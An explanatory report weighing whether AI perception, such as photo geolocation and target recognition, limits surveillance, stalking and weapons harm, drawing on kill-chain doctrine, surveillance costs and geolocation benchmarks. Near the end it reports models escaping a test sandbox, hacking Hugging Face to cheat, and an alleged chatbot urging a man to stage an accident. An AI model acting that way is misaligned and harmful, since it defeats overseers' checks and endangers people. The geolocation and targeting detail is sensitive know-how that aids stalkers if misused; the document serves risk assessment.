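# AI perception as a possible bottleneck for autonomous harm

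## What AI perception covers and what a bottleneck is

AI perception is the use of computer systems to work out from images, video or other sensor data what is in a scene, where it is and who is in it. Software has long done narrow versions of this, such as reading number plates. General AI models now do part of it too, including geolocation, which means working out where someone took a photo, or where a person is, from the content of the material rather than attached GPS data.

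A stranger who wants to use a holiday photo to locate and harm the person who posted it has to find the photo, link it to the right person, work out where it was taken, and check that the person is still there. Then a person or machine has to reach the place and act. An AI model that identifies the beach in the photo within seconds has completed one of these steps. How much danger this adds depends on how hard the other steps are, and on whether the stranger could have identified the beach anyway after an evening with a map. The same question arises on a larger scale for police forces, intelligence agencies and armies. Have the limits of machine perception held back surveillance, targeting and attack by machines? If so, developers and governments have a reason to monitor perception as a dangerous capability in its own right.

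### Four meanings of perception

The word "perception" can refer to coverage, recognition, inference or judgement, and progress in AI affects these unequally.

Coverage means whether a sensor recorded anything at all. It depends on cameras, satellites, phones and stored data, none of which a better model supplies. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models (general AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text) on 810 images from around the world. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor web search reliably helped when a picture held few clues. A model can, however, change how much of the existing coverage people use. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, notes that plenty of data useful for finding people is already free online, cheap to buy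 or held by intelligence services, and that the cost of analysts' time has kept much of it unused.

Recognition means naming or matching something the sensor recorded, such as identifying a shape as a truck, a sign's language as Portuguese, or a man as the same one seen in an earlier frame. Inference means combining clues that are inconclusive on their own. Better models improve both. One photo in Anthropic's tests showed a pub called the Stags Head. Two of the company's models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, matched the name to a more famous pub in New Zealand and gave wrong answers. A stronger model, Mythos 5, combined the name with other clues and correctly answered Cape Town. The task required recognition to read the name and inference to choose among the places that share it.

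Judgement concerns what a person is doing or intends. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates three levels of identification before an attack: whether something is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, "when possible", what it intends. A model will readily answer a question about intent, but testers have trouble checking the answer because they usually have no record of what a stranger intended. When a model guesses where a photo was taken, they can score the guess against the true coordinates. Anthropic did test whether models could sort people into targets of interest, their close associates and bystanders, but it used simulated social media accounts, so the researchers already knew the correct categories.

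### How a vision-language model locates a photo

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides these models into three parts. A visual encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, a language model does the reasoning and writes the answer, and a connecting mechanism lets the language model use the encoder's output. Most current encoders cut the image into small square patches and turn them into "visual tokens", the image equivalent of the word fragments a language model processes.

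*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, a Google model, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches down to a grid of 16 by 16. The language model therefore receives 256 visual tokens, each covering an area roughly 56 pixels on a side. A distant shop sign much smaller than that may leave little trace in the tokens. The visual tokens enter the language model alongside the user's question, so the same components process a request to work out where a photo was taken and a request to describe it.

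The ability to locate photos comes largely from captions. Older vision systems learned a fixed list of object categories from hand-labelled pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, CLIP computed a similarity score for every combination of image and text, more than a billion in all. Training raised the scores of the true pairs and lowered the scores of the false ones. Captions often mention places, so any visual feature that differs between Lisbon and Naples helps the model match photos of the two cities to the right captions. Radford and colleagues list geolocation among the tasks that CLIP learned during this training, without anyone having to label the photos for it.

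Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) tested that plausible explanation in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They ran photos through existing models and fitted a simple linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal numbers. They scored the formula by R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Models that had learned from images alone mostly averaged below 0.3. The larger models that had also learned from text averaged above 0.4, and reached about 0.8 on landmarks and street scenes. Food and close-ups of objects were the hardest to place. The best evidence for the role of text comes from two models trained on the same dataset. The one that used the text had 600 million parameters and outperformed an image-only model with 7 billion.

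A formula of this kind shows that a model contains location information, but not that the model's answers depend on it. To test for that dependence, Locatelli and colleagues took the numbers most associated with location from the model's processing of a photo of Rome's Trevi Fountain and swapped half of them into its processing of a photo of an Egyptian pyramid. The model then described "the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". The same treatment made longer answers unstable. Memorisation may explain part of the results, since the test photos came from public collections and developers do not fully disclose their training data. It probably does not explain all of them, because performance stayed much the same when images with captions about countries or coordinates were removed.

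### Purpose-built systems

Detectors, trackers and re-identification systems each produce one kind of output. In an example from *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025), an object detector marks every car in a video, while an instance search system retrieves every appearance of one particular car. Person re-identification is instance search for people. It matches images of the same person across cameras or times, whether or not the person's name is known. The system converts each image into a "numerical fingerprint" and looks for similar stored fingerprints. Some re-identification systems accept a written description of the person instead of a picture, but they still return matching images and do not answer questions about them. A tracker follows one designated object from frame to frame.

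Purpose-built geolocation systems have worked in a similar way. *Thinking with Map* (2026) describes two older approaches, one that assigns a photo to a cell on a map and one that retrieves the most similar picture from a database of photos with known locations. Both treat the image as a whole. A vision-language model can instead weigh the architecture, the climate and the lettering on a sign as separate pieces of evidence.

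A generally trained model can still perform worse on a specific task than one retrained for it. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how well CLIP could sort street views among eight areas of Greater Los Angeles. It was right 39% of the time, and retraining its image encoder for the task raised that to between 76% and 82%. However, about four fifths of the test images were within 50 metres of a training location, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar streets.

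The boundary between general and purpose-built systems is also blurry. Nguyen and colleagues found that instance search systems could pick out individual people even though their training data contained no humans. And a general model can write purpose-built software. In Anthropic's drone simulations, the AI models wrote the code that processed the camera images and flew the drone, rather than steering it themselves.

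### The kill chain

Armed forces divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain. The table follows the U.S. Air Force's version and marks the steps that involve perception.

| Step | What happens | Role of perception |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target, guided by commanders' priorities | Central: coverage and recognition |
| Fix | Analysts confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for an attack | Central: recognition and inference |
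| Track | Sensors follow it without a break; if they lose it, the force must fix it again and perhaps find it again | Central: coverage and recognition |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon and an intended effect, check legal limits and no-strike lists, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval | Small: staff rely on earlier findings, and the work is mostly judgement and authority |
| Engage | Staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order; the operator attacks | Partial: confirming identity and, for some weapons, steering |
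| Assess | Sensors gather information on the result, and staff recommend whether to attack again | Central: recognition and judgement |

Locating the holiday photo is part of "fix". Anthropic uses the same first two terms for intelligence work on people. "Find" means establishing who someone is and why they matter, and "fix" means locating them at a particular place and time.

Perception dominates four of the six steps, but those four may not take the most time. The Air Force warns that the "target" step can take the longest because staff have to satisfy so many requirements. A force that follows those requirements may save little time overall by detecting targets faster. An attacker who ignores them skips most of that step, so perception makes up a larger share of the remaining work. The steps can also merge. An armed drone that detects a target with its own camera may find and fix it almost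 at once.

Within "engage", perception matters most during terminal guidance, the steering of a weapon over the last stretch to its target. According to Anthropic, the operator of a current Ukrainian drone locks onto the target, and onboard machine vision then guides the drone over the last few hundred metres.

### Bottleneck, uplift and tracked capability

A bottleneck is the step whose improvement would most raise the success or the scale of the whole process. The bottleneck on success can be a different step from the bottleneck on scale. Suppose an agency can locate five people a day and has the staff to follow fifty. Locating is the bottleneck on scale, and hiring more staff would not increase the number of people followed. If nine in ten of those it locates slip away before anyone arrives, the bottleneck on success is tracking. The bottleneck also depends on the actor. A stalker with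 one victim has no problem of scale, and a small armed group may know where its enemy is but lack explosives. Anthropic expects shortages of materials to keep constraining many of the groups its models might otherwise help.

Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with an AI system than with the best tools they would otherwise have. A model can score very well on a test and still provide no uplift if an existing search engine or a patient hobbyist would have found the same answer. Anthropic states that it did not measure uplift directly. Risk also depends on more than a model's capability. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats risk as a product of the social setting as well, including how people use and regulate a model.

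A tracked capability is an ability that a developer or regulator measures regularly and ties to a threshold at which safeguards become mandatory.

### Two readings of autonomous harm

Autonomous harm occurs when a machine carries out some or all of the steps, from finding a target to acting on it, without a person directing each one. The term covers two quite different situations.

In one, a person uses a machine that acts alone for part of the way. One example is a drone operator who locks a target and leaves the final approach to onboard vision. Another would be a commander who sends out a weapon to select its own targets within an area. A human chose the purpose, even if the machine then hits the wrong person. In November 2026, a UN conference fell short of a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons because of US and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls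 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

In the second case, an AI system pursues goals that no person gave it and harms people in the process. A human attacker already has a motive and uses machine perception to replace labour or a vulnerable radio link. An AI system acting for itself would also need a motive, access to sensors and some means of acting in the physical world, so better perception would remove only one of several obstacles. Evidence from drones and surveillance mostly concerns human users and applies poorly to this case.

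### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can establish that perception is a bottleneck. Theory can identify the conditions under which the need to find a target would limit harm, but it can't show whether those conditions hold. Benchmark experiments measure how accurately a model performs on material with known answers, and they leave out most of what surrounds the task in practice. Tests by practitioners help fill that gap, especially tests by open-source intelligence (OSINT) investigators, who work from publicly available material, though these tests tend to be small.

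Simulations test whether a skill leads to an outcome, such as a drone reaching a vehicle, under conditions that the designers chose. Battlefield observation covers real conditions, but armies and manufacturers control much of the information and have reasons to exaggerate. Case reports can prove that someone used an AI system for surveillance or weapons work, but they seldom show how common this is or whether the person would have managed without it. The rules already in force show which abilities developers and governments have so far considered dangerous enough to restrict, but not whether they chose well.

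## The theory of why finding a target can limit harm

The case for calling perception a bottleneck starts from the idea that an attacker cannot deliberately harm a particular person without knowing where that person is. The full argument has four premises.

1. To harm a chosen target, an attacker must know which person or object it is and where it is, accurately and recently enough to act.
2. Many possible targets are safe mainly because finding them costs more than an attacker can or will pay.
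3. AI perception lowers that cost.
4. The attacker already has the will and the means to do the rest, or can get them cheaply.

If all four hold, better AI perception will lead to more harm.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, but it covers only chosen targets. Someone who shells a city at random does not need to locate anyone in it. Premise 3 has to be tested by experiment. The theoretical dispute is mostly over premises 2 and 4, which together limit the argument to attackers who are able and willing to act but do not know where the target is.

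### The price of following someone

In civilian life, the argument is about the cost of labour. Anthropic writes that what protects people from intelligence targeting is often "not secrecy so much as cost", because analysts take so long to search and connect scattered data. The company expects cheaper analysis to let individuals and small groups do this work, and to let well-staffed agencies use more of the data they hold. In one test on simulated social media accounts, a typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst around 2.5 hours just to read. The model Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes. This comparison is rough, and it leaves out the time a careful user would spend checking the answer.

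The idea is older than language models. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 U.S. Supreme Court case, police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant monitoring would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so only an unusually important investigation could have justified it.

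Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) did in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $50 per working hour. Covert pursuit takes around five agents, because the target may leave in any direction, and their five cars add a total of $25 an hour. Installing and removing a GPS tracker takes four agent-hours, and the service fee is about $40 a month.

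| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit on foot with five agents | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the network operator | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

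Over 28 days, five-car pursuit costs 770 times as much as GPS tracking. The beeper, an older device whose signal agents had to follow from within a few miles, cost only about 60% less than pursuit because two agents still had to stay on duty. Costs fell much further once the technology no longer needed anyone on duty. Bankston and Soltani proposed a legal rule based on this difference in cost, under which using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if the old one costs at least ten times as much. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

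Their figures are estimates rather than police accounts, and they cover the cost of tracking a suspect whom police have already identified, which is a different task from finding an unknown person. The figures also exclude equipment and the cost of reviewing the location data afterwards. Once trackers and phones had made location data nearly free to collect, the analyst's time spent on this review became a much larger share of the expense, and a general AI model can take over that work.

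### Hiding and finding in war

Nuclear strategists have studied the same contest for decades. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike, so its weapons have to survive. Political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers are eroding this ability. "Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists three traditional protections: hardening weapons in silos and bunkers, hiding them, and having many of them.

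Accuracy was the bottleneck for attacks on missile silos, while finding the target was the bottleneck for attacks on mobile launchers and submarines. A silo stays in one place, so an attacker can know its location years in advance. But according to Lieber and Press, a U.S. submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a silo in 1985, compared with about 90% by 2017. In a review of their article, Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that mobile launchers and submarines have always been relatively easy to destroy but that locating all of them was nearly impossible. During the 1991 Gulf War, the U.S.-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

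Lieber and Press believe that finding targets is getting easier. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that AI now helps sort raw intelligence and pick out moving or concealed targets from background noise. Drones can also reveal routines, such as preferred routes and patrol areas, because they can watch a site continuously instead of taking occasional snapshots. He warns against evaluating sensors one at a time, since the United States has historically hunted submarines and missiles with many kinds of sensor at once. A forum post, *AI and ISR*, connects this to the labour-cost argument. Its author, who disclaims expertise in strategy, suggests that launchers stayed hidden partly because sensors collected more data than human analysts could search in time.

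An attacker attempting a disarming strike must find nearly every weapon, because even a few that survive could be catastrophic for the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per launcher, it is about 82%. A small improvement in an already good sensor system can therefore matter a great deal in a disarming strike, while the same improvement would raise a stalker's chance of finding one person by only four percentage points.

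It is less clear how far the balance has moved. Lieber and Press write that finding concealed forces "remains a major challenge". Ludvik points out that they analysed sensor coverage using North Korea's road network, and that they admit in a footnote that the results do not carry over to countries as large as Russia or China. Their submarine evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet ballistic missile submarine. Present capabilities are secret. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. A 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society (APS) offers the partial answer that submarines under construction must evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years as well as today's. That is a reason for caution about the future,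 but it doesn't show that anyone can find the submarines now.

### Whether targets can adapt

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that better sensing has transformed even conventional war. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones helping to find targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle sees a slow, steady trend rather than a break. He doesn't see heavy tank losses as a break either, since Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year. He thinks the change has been gradual because armies adapt. Russia jammed the GPS signals that guided Ukraine's rockets, and troops on both sides spread out, took cover and concealed themselves.

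His casualty estimate assumes that artillery caused 85% of Russian losses, and it uses the Ukrainian defence ministry's count. If the ministry exaggerated, the true rate was lower, which would strengthen Biddle's case. A bigger problem is that the estimate averages all rounds, most of them unguided, so it cannot isolate the effect of finding a target by drone. It also omits what troops gave up to survive. Military historian Trevor Dupuy wrote in 1987 that firepower "kills, disrupts, suppresses, and causes dispersion", and complained in the same passage, reproduced in the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities*, that analysts tend to forget the dispersion. Soldiers who scatter and stay under cover may avoid being hit, but they will struggle to mass for an attack. Better sensing can therefore have a large military effect without a high casualty rate.

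Later writers disagree about whether adaptation is keeping up. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that developments in Ukraine, taken together, amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how wars work. *The Dead Zone and the Empty Battlefield*, by U.S. Army authors at the Modern War Institute, describes dispersion as losing its value against large numbers of precision weapons. But *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes rapid improvement in counter-drone technology and suggests that the drone dominance of 2022 and 2023 may not return.

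*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a Foreign Policy Research Institute report, describes this pattern as "coevolution", in which hiding and hunting change in response to each other. AI can help both the hiders and the hunters. Press cites a debate over whether AI will be as good at deceiving sensors as at interpreting them. He adds that even the sceptics expect the operators of nuclear forces to become less confident that their weapons will survive.

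Private individuals are much less able to adapt than armies. A commander can order a unit to disperse, but most people don't know that anyone is looking for them, and they can't withdraw a photo that others have copied. Biddle's objection is therefore serious for battlefield targeting but applies much less to someone whose old pictures become searchable when a new model comes out.

### Two models of a bottleneck

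Simple arithmetic can distinguish a bottleneck on success from a bottleneck on scale more precisely. All the numbers in this part are invented.

Suppose an attack has four steps: finding the target, fixing its exact position, reaching it and hitting it. If any step fails, the attack fails. Each step's probability of success applies only to attacks that got through the previous step, so multiplying the four probabilities gives the overall chance of success.

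| Change | Find × fix × reach × hit | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Find rises to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Fix becomes perfect | 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Reach becomes perfect | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Hit becomes perfect | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.04 |

Raising the probability of one step from *p* to *q* multiplies the overall chance by *q/p*. Since no probability can exceed 1, improving a step can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*. In this example, that limit is tenfold for finding but only 1.25-fold for reaching. The same AI model's usefulness may therefore vary greatly between attackers. An attacker who starts with a 0.9 chance of finding the target, perhaps because they used to live together, could raise their overall chance by at most 11% with a perfect search tool.

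The increase to 0.18 assumes that better finding leaves the other probabilities unchanged, which is optimistic for the attacker. Targets that were hard to find may also be hard to reach. If the newly found targets have a 0.4 chance of being reachable rather than 0.8, the overall figure is 0.10, which is still five times the original but only a little over half of 0.18.

In the second model, which concerns scale, the slowest step limits the whole process. A security agency might collect data on 1,000 people a week but have only enough analysts to examine 20 of them and enough officers to pursue 60. It could then pursue 20 people a week. If AI raised the number examined to 1,000, the agency could pursue 60. Analysis would have increased fiftyfold but pursuit only threefold, and more analysis wouldn't increase pursuit further until the agency hired more officers.

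*Obstructive Warfare*, a 2024 paper on military AI, anticipates a shift of this kind in war, with armies running short of munitions if AI speeds up the path from sensor to weapon and factories do not keep pace. More harm is possible where acting on the information takes few resources. A government can refuse someone a passport without sending an officer to their home, and being watched can itself be a harm even if nobody acts on the information.

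Real probabilities and capacities are hard to obtain. In computer security, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. It identifies these stages using records of past breaches and expert estimates of the relative cost of each phase. Anthropic's targeting and drone evaluations do not estimate the cost of each step in the kill chain, so they cannot show which step was holding attackers back.

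### Substitutes, materials and motives

In the product model, every step is indispensable, but attackers can often compensate for a weak step. Ten independent attempts with a 2% chance each give about an 18% chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt with an 18% chance. An attacker with plenty of cheap weapons may therefore not need better perception. An informant can also replace a camera. Nuclear planners long used explosive power to compensate for poor accuracy. Press explains that a warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving the typical miss distance allows a warhead one eighth as powerful to do the same job.

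However, substitution takes far more resources when the attacker knows very little about where the target is. Area grows with the square of distance, so if the attacker's estimate of the location is off by up to ten times as far, there is a hundred times as much ground to search or bombard. Repeated attempts also warn the target. Perception can also substitute for other resources, as when onboard vision replaces a skilled pilot or a radio link that an enemy can jam. This makes it valuable even to an attacker who had no trouble finding the target.

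A more damaging objection is that attackers may lack something other than knowledge. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno describes an actor climbing a ladder towards a harmful outcome. The rungs include money, materials, personnel and expertise, and AI can supply only some of the missing ones. Research in biology shows why measuring only one of these can mislead. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Better photo-location scores might likewise lead to few additional attacks.

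Whether finding a target limits harm depends on the attacker. Police forces and armies already have vehicles, weapons and staff, so they are more likely to lack information. A violent former partner needs few materials, while an armed group that wants to build guided drones needs many more.

A lack of motive can also limit harm before the difficulty of finding a target does. Ludvik notes that in past crises between a small nuclear power and a much stronger rival, the stronger side never carried out a disarming strike, even though the small arsenals might not have survived one. Conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography helped to prevent such strikes. This is good evidence against assuming that visible targets will be attacked. But how strong a motive must be depends partly on how much money and time a search takes. Alito observed that expensive surveillance was worthwhile only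 in unusually important cases. When a search takes minutes, mild suspicion or curiosity may be enough to prompt one.

### Defenders and bystanders

Defenders can use perception too. Press writes that more sensitive radars have greatly enlarged the area that a missile defence system can protect. The evidence that AI helps defenders is better for computer networks than for physical security. Musheno describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used AI after an intrusion to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. Anthropic considers it an open question whether defenders could gain a similar advantage in privacy and physical security.

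Better AI perception may help defenders less than attackers, because a defender has to watch everywhere while an attacker can choose the time and place. The defensive benefits also don't reach everyone at risk. A military base with its own cameras may spot an approaching drone sooner, but a person whose photo reveals their street can at best use the same AI model to check a picture before posting it.

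Better recognition might also reduce mistaken harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. It detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. It will flag about 9 launchers and 100 other vehicles, so 92% of its alerts will be wrong. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, about 10 of its 19 alerts will be wrong. For a force that wants to avoid killing civilians, this is a substantial improvement. Recognition can also help machines outside war avoid injuring people. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) treats the perception of danger as a safety problem for robots and assistive AI systems.

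Total harm depends on how often the force attacks as well as how often it makes mistakes. If mistakes per strike fall by half and the number of strikes triples, mistaken harm rises by 50%. Nuclear strategists have worried about a similar effect. Press expects more accurate weapons to reduce civilian deaths from a disarming strike, but notes that this may lower inhibitions against launching one. Ludvik likewise thinks greater accuracy makes a first strike more attractive. Both write about weapons' accuracy rather than target recognition, but leaders who trusted a machine to distinguish soldiers from civilians would be similarly tempted to attack.

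Civilian harm also depends on how the people under attack respond. *Obstructive Warfare* predicts that fighters will move into cities to offset faster kill chains, causing more civilian casualties. An attacker who wants to kill civilians will use better recognition to do so. The claim that better recognition spares bystanders is therefore most plausible when a force already intends to spare them, the number of attacks stays roughly constant, and its enemy does not hide among civilians.

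### An AI system acting on its own

An AI system pursuing its own harmful goals would use perception somewhat differently from a human attacker. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* describes AI in the physical world as a loop in which the system senses, acts, and then senses the consequences. Perception would help it find a target and check whether its last action had worked. Without that feedback, it would have to rely on a person's reports or on a plan made in advance.

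An AI system acting online doesn't need cameras. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to obtain information that helped them cheat. Musheno's account of the incident involves software vulnerabilities and access privileges, but no physical perception. The incident is evidence that AI systems can carry out long sequences of harmful actions without anyone directing each step, but it doesn't show whether better vision would make such sequences more likely in the physical world.

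*The Case for Physical AI Safety* identifies a different obstacle, which is that an AI without a body depends on a person to act for it. The post calls this the "human bottleneck" and notes that a robot would not have it. It discusses a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there. He waited for a truck that did not arrive, then went home. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, the chatbot already had an address and still needed a person to carry out the plan.

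Little has been published on this case, and much of it is forum posts. The product model still shows what evidence would be useful. For an AI system acting alone, the calculation needs extra factors for motive, access to sensors and a means of acting. If the chance of having all three is one in a thousand, even perfect perception cannot raise the overall chance above that. If a company has already connected the system to cameras and armed drones, the factors for sensors and means of acting are close to 1, and perception could matter as much as it does for a human attacker.

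## Benchmark experiments on locating people from photos and text

The product model needs a probability for each step of an attack, and researchers have often measured one such step, working out where someone took a photo. In a geolocation benchmark, researchers remove the GPS coordinates from photos, ask a model where the camera was, and measure the distance between the guess and the true position. The result's implications for the person in the picture depend on which photos the researchers chose and how they summarized thousands of distances in a single figure.

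### What the scores reward

One common measure is the median distance error, the distance from the true location within which half of a model's guesses fall. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) notes that a few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate the mean error. The median is steadier, but it doesn't show how accurate the best guesses are. A model that placed 49% of photos at the right doorstep and the rest in the wrong hemisphere would have a very large median error and still be dangerous.

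Benchmarks therefore also report the share of guesses that fall within a fixed radius of the true location. The usual radii are 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which researchers label street, city, region, country and continent. The "street" label overstates the precision, since a circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometres, and in a dense city tens of thousands of people may live inside it. Even so, the 1 km share is the most relevant of the usual measures to whether a stranger could find somebody.

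Many papers also use the scoring system from GeoGuessr, an online game that shows players a place in Google Street View (panoramic photos taken mostly along roads) and asks them to mark it on a world map. GeoGuessr does not publish its formula, but Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, and players who analysed the game estimate that it is about 5000·exp(−d/1492.7), where d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location.

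| Error | Points out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 |

*X Marks the Spot* describes the score as rewarding fine-grained accuracy, which is true only in the sense that points fall fastest near the target. Moving a guess from the right town to the right street earns 15 points, while moving it from 2,000 km away to 200 km away earns more than 3,000. This suits a game played on a world map. The first improvement would matter more to a stalker, since a guess that is 200 km off is about as useless to them as one that is 2,000 km off.

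Averaging the scores adds another distortion. A model that is exactly right on 95% of photos and gives no answer on the other 5% could find someone's house, but it averages 4,750 points, the same as a model that always misses by 77 km.

### The 2025 baseline

In tests in early 2025, general models with no special training for the task located street scenes far more accurately than ordinary people did. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,602 Street View images from 1,563 cities in 88 countries, each from a random point near a city and facing a random direction. OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median error of 183 km. It named the right country 85% of the time but the right city only 14% of the time. Eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience, including some of the paper's co-authors, had a median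 error of 3,737 km. Eight people is a small sample, but the choice of volunteers is unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap.

The kind of photo affects accuracy as much as the choice of model does. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of images. The strongest model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photos within 1 km of their true location on a set resembling social media posts. On two sets of Flickr photos, it placed 23% and 19% within 1 km. On 500 street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% even within 100 km.

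The 61% figure deserves some caution as a measure of the risk to people who post photos, a use for which it has attracted attention. About 85% of the images in that set contain text, so many of the correct answers may have come from reading signs. Every model's score on the set is also a whole percentage, which suggests that the test used only about 100 of the set's 1,000 photos. A sample of that size would give the figure a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points in either direction.

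Street views are not always hard to locate. Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built panoramas from the world's 1,000 most populous cities and tested most models on 300 of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% within 1 km. Each panorama showed four directions, and big cities have many shop signs and stations, whereas Grainge and colleagues included rural roads. A picture's contents seem to matter more than whether it was taken by a mapping car or a phone.

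Zhang and Cheng also noticed that the models tended to be either very accurate or very wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean error was 141 km, but its median was only about 1 km. They suggest that a model either finds a decisive clue, such as a place name, or relies on a general impression. Spanish colonial architecture, for example, fits Mexico City, Lima and Madrid equally well, so a model guessing from it can be wrong by thousands of kilometres. If this is right, an attacker's problem is often knowing which answers to trust, and none of the usual scores measures how easy that is.

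Extra tools had mixed effects. When Jay and colleagues let models turn the camera and guess five times, the mean error of the larger models fell by 28% to 31%. Adding results from Google Lens, a reverse image search, nearly doubled GPT-4o's median error, from 197 to 368 km. Measured country accuracy in the same experiment fell from 80% to under 4%. That is hard to reconcile with a median error of 368 km, so part of the decline may come from how the model formatted its answers.

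A system can win most of its GeoGuessr games without locating photos precisely. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mission*, built ETHAN to make a vision-language model reason through an image step by step. It won 85% of its games, but its accuracy at 1 km was only 28.7%. An earlier paper on the system, *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), reports an average of 4,550 points for ETHAN and 4,120 for its human opponents. Under the scoring formula, those averages correspond to errors of about 141 and 289 km. Liu and colleagues describe the absolute accuracy of the models they tested as often low.

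### Photos that people would want to keep private

Most of these benchmarks use landmarks, holiday pictures or roads. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues instead took 500 iPhone photos in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. According to Zhang and Cheng, an early version of the study tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 selfies. The later version compared 13 models with 268 people recruited online, who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation.

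The study counted a guess as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres), the radius that California's privacy law uses to define precise geolocation. Reasoning models averaged 11.6% with one guess and 15.0% with three, about twice the rate of the human participants. GPT-5 reached 22.0% with three guesses. Accuracy was highest for pictures of people away from home. It was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes with nobody identifiable, and about 3 points lower again for pictures of people at home. The photos that would do the most harm if misused were therefore the hardest to locate, at least for 2025 models.

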